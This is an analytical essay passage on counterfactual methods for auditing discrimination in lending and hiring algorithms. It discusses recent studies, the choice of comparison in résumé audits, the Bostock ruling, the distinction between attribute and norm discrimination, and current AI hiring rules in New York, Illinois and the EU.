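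*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026), a recent study of mortgages, gives the neighbourhood yet another place in the causal model, listing the characteristics of the applicant's census tract among the factors that causally precede race and adjusting for them. It analyses 89,465 applications made in New York State in 2022, in which lenders refused Black applicants 7.9 percentage points more often. The study attributes about 77 percent of this gap, or 6.1 points, to applicants' finances, and calls the remaining 1.8 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

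| Study | Position of the neighbourhood | Treatment of differences due to neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues | Effect of race | Included in the effect of race |
| Rho and colleagues | Possible hidden cause of race and the score | Counted as spurious |
| Rajamanickam | Background that precedes race | Removed by adjustment |

The split into 77 and 23 percent is also unreliable if hidden factors affect both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions. Rajamanickam assumes that there are hidden factors of this kind, such as neighbourhood disinvestment, and says that the method allows for them. But the proof treats the refusal rate among people who happen to have certain finances as the rate that would result from giving people those finances, and hidden common causes can make these rates differ. If applicants with large debts tend to live where valuers underestimate house prices,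 some refusals that seem to come from debt actually come from the valuations, and the direct share could be larger or smaller than reported.

These methods are still rarely applied to real lending. Rajamanickam cites a review of 414 articles from 2013 to 2024 in which no study had applied counterfactual fairness to real credit data, because causal diagrams are hard to specify.

### Audits without a model of the population

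Two recent methods avoid the problem by not claiming to know what a person's record would have been had they belonged to another group. Popoola and Sheppard match each loan applicant with a real applicant from the other group who has similar finances and the same outcome in the data. They exclude features such as postcode and educational institution from the matching because these are closely related to race or class. They state that they "do not claim causal counterfactual validity".

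In the loan example, matching would pair our Black applicant with a White applicant who also earns $45,000. In the causal model, however, their background factors are quite different, because he or she earns $5,000 less than the average White applicant, whereas our applicant earns $8,000 more than the average Black applicant. Her White counterfactual would also earn $8,000 more than the average for their group, which comes to $58,000.

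Popoola and Sheppard use the pairs to test whether a system relies on the same features for both people. On a German credit dataset with gender as the protected attribute, three standard methods for equalising outcomes gave about 90 percent of applicants the same decision as their match but weighted the features differently. That share fell to 17 percent when the system was trained to weight features consistently. On American mortgage data with race as the protected attribute, it fell from about half to 1 percent.

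Some of the inconsistency may be unrelated to gender or race. Matched applicants still differ in their finances and in every unmatched feature, and according to the paper, this can produce different weightings even in a system that treats all groups alike. On artificial data where the correct decision depended only on finances, 39 percent of people still fell into the inconsistent category under ordinary training. Comparing matched pairs within the same group would show how much inconsistency to expect from imperfect matching.

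*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) sorts features into merit features and proxies for protected attributes. The audit sets the proxies to the privileged group's values, keeps the merit features fixed and rescores the person. Barach calls the method "model based, not causal", meaning that it measures how the system uses its inputs and makes no claim about causation in the world.

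Barach tested the method on census data, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for advancing to the next stage of hiring. The neutralised features were sex, race and being 40 or over, so this was column flipping applied to three columns at once. It changed 8.0 percent of decisions. In 0.90 percent of all cases, a rejected person would have advanced. In about 7 percent, a person who had advanced would have been rejected, which suggests that the new values did not always favour the applicant.

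The size of the change in score identified the altered decisions with an accuracy of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for group membership, where 0.5 is chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same change in score determines which decisions count as altered. Reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the largest changes found 55 percent of the people the audit defines as wrongly rejected, which is a more useful result for an employer.

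Correcting all the altered decisions raised the ratio of women's success rate to men's from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below the 0.80 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to correlation between merit features, such as education and working hours, and the protected attributes. The same problem arises at the invented bank, where treating postcode as a proxy and setting it to the White average of 6 raises the applicant's score only from 55 to 57, because her income still reflects the effects of descent and postcode. Classifying income as merit is therefore a decision to leave those effects out of the audit.

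## Which comparison counts as discrimination

Holding income fixed because it counts as merit is one way to choose a contrast, the pair of cases whose treatment an audit compares. Even a perfectly consistent alignment does not determine which contrast to use. Gender might affect how an employer treats engineers differently from how it treats secretaries, and the causal model does not determine which effect matters. Mossé and colleagues therefore require a contrast to have what they call normative relevance, meaning that the two résumés must represent groups an employer ought to treat alike. The auditor has to defend this claim on moral grounds.

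### Common and rare applicants

Suppose an auditor takes a mechanical engineer's résumé and changes the name from Andrew to Anne. If 900 men and 60 women in the country could have sent that résumé, the swap compares a common kind of man with a rare kind of woman. The result may reveal little about how the employer treats women in general. The employer could treat male and female engineers alike and still prefer men for the office jobs that most of its female applicants want.

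Making the contrast more typical can make it worse. If the auditor also changed the profession to one that more women enter, such as primary teaching, the employer would probably respond to the profession. A group can also be the right one to study even if it is rare. For example, Mossé and colleagues imagine an auditor who believes that women who study engineering should have the same job opportunities as men who do. In the 2025 draft, they give the parallel example of Black students who attended mostly White schools.

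The standard résumé experiment also depends on a moral choice of this kind. Hu observes in Phenomenal World that researchers match Greg and Jamal on the contents of their résumés, but not on favourite colour, pets or taste in music. By leaving these out, researchers assume that a difference in favourite colour, for example, would not justify a difference in treatment.

The 2025 draft's one limit is that neither group in the comparison may be completely empty. The draft connects this with Tolbert's argument that race and social class are so closely correlated that some combinations hardly occur, which violates positivity, a standard requirement of causal inference. An auditor may find it hard to find two résumés that differ only in the name and that both correspond to large, representative groups.

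This limit is too strict for some of the cases that matter most. If a profession has kept out every Black applicant for decades, no Black person may have the résumé of a senior member. How employers would treat the first Black person who did still matters, and an auditor can find out by writing that résumé. Positivity matters when researchers rely on records of real people, because they cannot learn from cases that never occurred.

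### Two actors in skirts

When auditors send people instead of résumés, they also have to decide how those people dress. In Hu's example of the two job interviews, both actors wear skirts. Some invented figures for the share of interviews that lead to an offer show how much this decision can matter:

| | In a suit | In a skirt |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 30% | 10% |
| Woman | 24% | 28% |

If both actors wear suits, the woman's chance of an offer is 6 percentage points lower than the man's. If both wear skirts, it is 18 points higher. If they dress conventionally, with the woman in a skirt and the man in a suit, her chance is 2 points lower. If they swap clothes, it is 14 points higher.

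All four figures are correct, so the auditor has to choose the one that fits the purpose of the audit. An auditor who wants to learn how the employer treats most male and female applicants should have each actor dress conventionally. Mossé and colleagues describe an auditor who puts both in skirts to compare a gender-conforming woman with a gender-nonconforming man. This is reasonable for an auditor concerned about men who break conventions of dress, although the 18-point gap combines the employer's response to gender with its response to nonconformity. Comparing the man in a skirt with the same man in a suit would show that he loses 20 points by breaking the convention.

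This audit can hold dress fixed even if dress is part of gender. If dress replaces the sports club in the earlier rule, an applicant counts as a woman when at least two of three cues (name, pronouns and dress) are feminine. The man in a skirt has one feminine cue and the woman has three, so the rule still assigns them different genders. But an applicant with a feminine name and masculine pronouns would count as a woman if they wore a skirt and as a man if they wore a suit.

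### The comparison in Bostock

U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about a choice of this kind in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). Clayton County fired Gerald Bostock soon after he joined a gay softball league. A skydiving company fired Donald Zarda days after he mentioned that he was gay, and a funeral home fired Aimee Stephens after she wrote that she would live and work as a woman. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire anyone "because of" sex. The Court decided by six votes to three that firing someone for being gay or transgender violates this law.

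The majority assumed, for the sake of argument, that "sex" refers only to biology. It then applied a but-for test, under which a court must "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". It imagined two employees, both attracted to men, whom the employer considers alike except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires only the man, it is firing him for an attraction it accepts in the woman.

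Justice Alito's dissent objected that this comparison "loads the dice", because the two employees also differ in sexual orientation. He added two more employees to the example:

| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Fired | Kept |
| Woman | Kept | Fired |

The two people who lose their jobs differ in sex and in the sex they are attracted to, but both are attracted to their own sex. Alito inferred that this was the employer's real motive. The majority compares the gay man with the woman who is attracted to men, who keeps her job, while the dissent compares him with the woman who is attracted to women, who loses hers.

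The instruction to change one thing at a time cannot settle the dispute, because each side can say that it changes only the man's sex. The example involves three variables: a person's sex, the sex they are attracted to, and whether they are gay or straight. Any two of these determine the third, so a modular model can contain only two of them. If the model contains sex and the sex a person is attracted to, changing sex alone turns the gay man into a straight woman. If it contains sex and orientation, changing sex alone turns him into a lesbian, who is attracted to women instead of men.

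Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, made a similar criticism before the ruling, arguing that people choose the comparison to fit what they already regard as discriminatory. One of their examples, raised by the employers' side, is a man who uses the women's shower at work. If we change only his sex, we get a woman using the women's shower, and nobody objects to her, so the majority's method makes sex a cause of his exclusion. Someone who thinks separate showers are acceptable must either choose a different comparison, as the employers did, or argue that the exclusion does not treat him worse.

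The majority's better argument against averaging was that the statute protects individuals. Being male gets employees attracted to men fired and keeps employees attracted to women from being fired, so if the two groups are equally large, the average effect of sex is zero. On the majority's reading, an employer that fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine has broken the law twice, even if it treats women and men equally well overall.

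An alignment can express the disagreement as one about what gender is. Mossé and colleagues suggest using their four-valued gender variable, in which a man attracted to men counts as a gender-nonconforming man. Changing his orientation would change his gender in this sense and save his job. The employer can no longer defend itself by saying that it treats gay men and lesbians equally, because it penalises both for nonconformity.

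This alignment makes the firing an effect of gender by definition, and a judge who thinks the statute refers only to biology can reject it. Causal consistency gives this alignment some support, because this employer treats conforming and nonconforming men in opposite ways. That is a reason to record conformity somewhere in the model, but it does not show that "sex" in the statute includes conformity.

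Dembroff and colleagues challenge the majority's method with the example of an employer who fires men and women alike for being emotive, sensitive and caring at work, because he despises qualities he considers effeminate. If we change an emotive man's sex but not his manner, he is still fired, so the method finds no difference. The dissent's method does find one, because it compares an emotive man, who breaks the convention for men, with a woman who breaks the convention for women. She is unemotional, so she keeps her job. Whether a comparison detects an employer's ideas about men and women thus depends on what those ideas are.

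### A different race or a different meaning of race

Because of cases like this one, Dembroff and colleagues want courts to look for a social explanation instead of asking what would have happened if one person's sex had been different. That question suits accidents, where we want to know whether a driver's action caused an injury. To illustrate social explanation, they describe Gideon, who does not let a child called Oona watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". The explanation for his decision lies in what people expect of children and of the adults who look after them, not in her age alone.

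They apply the same reasoning to *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), in which an accounting firm passed over a woman for partnership partly because it found her too aggressive. Her manner explains the decision only when combined with the norm that women should not be aggressive. They propose that a court establish which expectations society attaches to a sex, ask whether those expectations explain the treatment, and then use a moral theory to decide whether the treatment was wrong.

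Mossé and colleagues argue in the 2025 draft that this is still a causal explanation, but one that uses a different contrast. We can ask whether Gideon would have let Oona watch if she had been an adult. We can also ask whether he would have let her watch as a child if childhood did not involve adults supervising what children see. They distinguish two notions of discrimination accordingly:

- In *attribute discrimination*, the worse treatment would not have occurred if this person's race had been different.
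- In *norm discrimination*, it would not have occurred if race itself had been made up differently.

In terms of causal abstraction, testing for attribute discrimination means keeping the alignment fixed and changing a person's features until the person belongs to another race. Testing for norm discrimination means replacing the alignment and working out what would follow. The draft favors neither test, and the later manuscript omits the distinction.

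Representing a change of norms requires changing the equations of the lower-level model as well as the alignment. An alignment only sorts people's features into categories, so a new one changes Oona's label but not what Gideon allows. The equations must change for his behaviour to respond to the new norms. There are many ways to change them, and the draft gives no rule for choosing one.

The critics have good reasons to care about norms. Dembroff and colleagues suggest that the law forbids discrimination by sex but not by shoe size because it aims to change some of the meanings that society attaches to sex. A focus on norms also covers rules that apply equally to everyone. If a firm promotes only people who have never missed work or arrived late, it disadvantages women, because society assigns them more caregiving. Changing an employee's sex while keeping her attendance record the same would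 not reveal this disadvantage.

Attribute discrimination is still the better notion for judging a particular employer or AI system. Suppose a man refuses to hire women only because a female teacher once humiliated him. He would refuse to hire them no matter what society expected of women, so his conduct would not be norm discrimination, but it is plainly sex discrimination. The norm contrast can also be too broad. If the social norms that make up race had been different, a Black applicant might have inherited more money, and every lender that considers wealth would have treated the applicant better. That difference in treatment may be a good reason to change society or the rules of lending, but it does not distinguish a lender that reacts to race from one that doesn't.

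An auditor can also test for attribute discrimination by submitting two applications, but cannot submit one from a society with different norms. Being easier to test does not make attribute discrimination an artificial notion, since activists were already using audits against discrimination in the 1950s, as the 2025 draft points out.

### What current rules require

Most rules on AI in hiring do not require a counterfactual test of either kind. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a bias audit and publish information about it, according to a summary on JD Supra. Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates how often the tool selects applicants of each sex, each race and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. The audit compares actual applicants without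 changing any of their attributes.

The ratio of the groups' selection rates can differ sharply from the result of a name swap. Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of men with a useful certificate and 20 percent of men without one, but 44 and 14 percent of the corresponding women. If 40 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women hold the certificate, the tool selects 32 percent of each group. The ratio is 1, even though changing a man's name to a woman's lowers his chance of selection by 6 percentage points.

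Selection rates can also differ by gender when swapping names has no effect. If the tool selects 50 percent of certificate holders and 20 percent of everyone else regardless of gender, swapping names doesn't change the outcome. But if 60 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women hold the certificate, the tool selects 38 percent of the men and 26 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.68.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York's state comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies in November 2026 to expect more aggressive enforcement from the responsible agency, though this advice was about the agency's work in general. Illinois has gone further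 than requiring audits. Since January 2026, its law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk and will require their developers to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but it does not prescribe a counterfactual test. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

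American federal law comes closest to a counterfactual test in its rules on *disparate treatment*, its term for direct discrimination. These rules include the but-for test in *Bostock*, but the U.S. Supreme Court also requires the difference in treatment to be intentional. The *Bostock* majority imagined a form with a single box for applicants who are "either black or Catholic". An employer that rejects everyone who ticks it breaks the law even if it never learns which description applies, because it chose a rule that depends on race and religion. A company that buys a screening model has usually not knowingly chosen such a rule. A name swap can therefore show that race affected the model's decision without settling whether the company intended the difference in treatment.

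*Disparate impact* requires no intent. It covers practices that apply to everyone but disadvantage one group without a sufficient business reason, and the usual evidence is a comparison of selection rates. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order did not change the statute, and individuals can still sue under it.

After a long series of job rejections, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants (*Mobley v. Workday*). A federal court in California let his disparate-impact claims proceed in 2024, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the court preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. Workday could not defeat disparate-impact claims just by showing that its software gives the same answer when only the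 applicant's name changes.

### When an audit finds no difference

A single relevant contrast can reveal discrimination, but ruling discrimination out would require testing every such contrast. Mossé and colleagues note that an auditor who finds no gap between male and female names must still assume that no other comparison matters, such as one based on the schools that women and men typically attend. A model might ignore names but mark down graduates of women's colleges, and if those colleges are part of gender, or signal it, the auditor has tested the wrong feature.

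Hu adds in Phenomenal World that treating identical résumés equally is "a low bar" for non-discrimination. An employer can meet it and still give heavy weight to an unpaid internship that few Black applicants could afford.

An average effect of zero can also hide effects on individuals, as it could for the employer in *Bostock*. An auditor can look for such cases by reporting how often a swap changes the decision in each direction, using pairs of names from the same group as a control.

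Other gaps are too small for an audit to detect. Mossé and colleagues cite an argument by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that small differences can accumulate into large disadvantages. Suppose a company promotes people through five stages and passes 50 percent of White candidates and 48 percent of Black candidates at each stage. About 3.1 percent of White candidates and 2.5 percent of Black candidates pass all five, so a Black candidate's chance is about 18 percent lower. An audit of one stage with 1,000 applications from each group has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so it would probably miss the 2-point gap.

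Narayanan also points out that a résumé audit covers only one step in hiring. If most discrimination happens at the interview, an audit of callbacks will miss it. Likewise, if a company uses a language model to choose which candidates its managers interview, even a very large audit of the model cannot detect discrimination by the managers.
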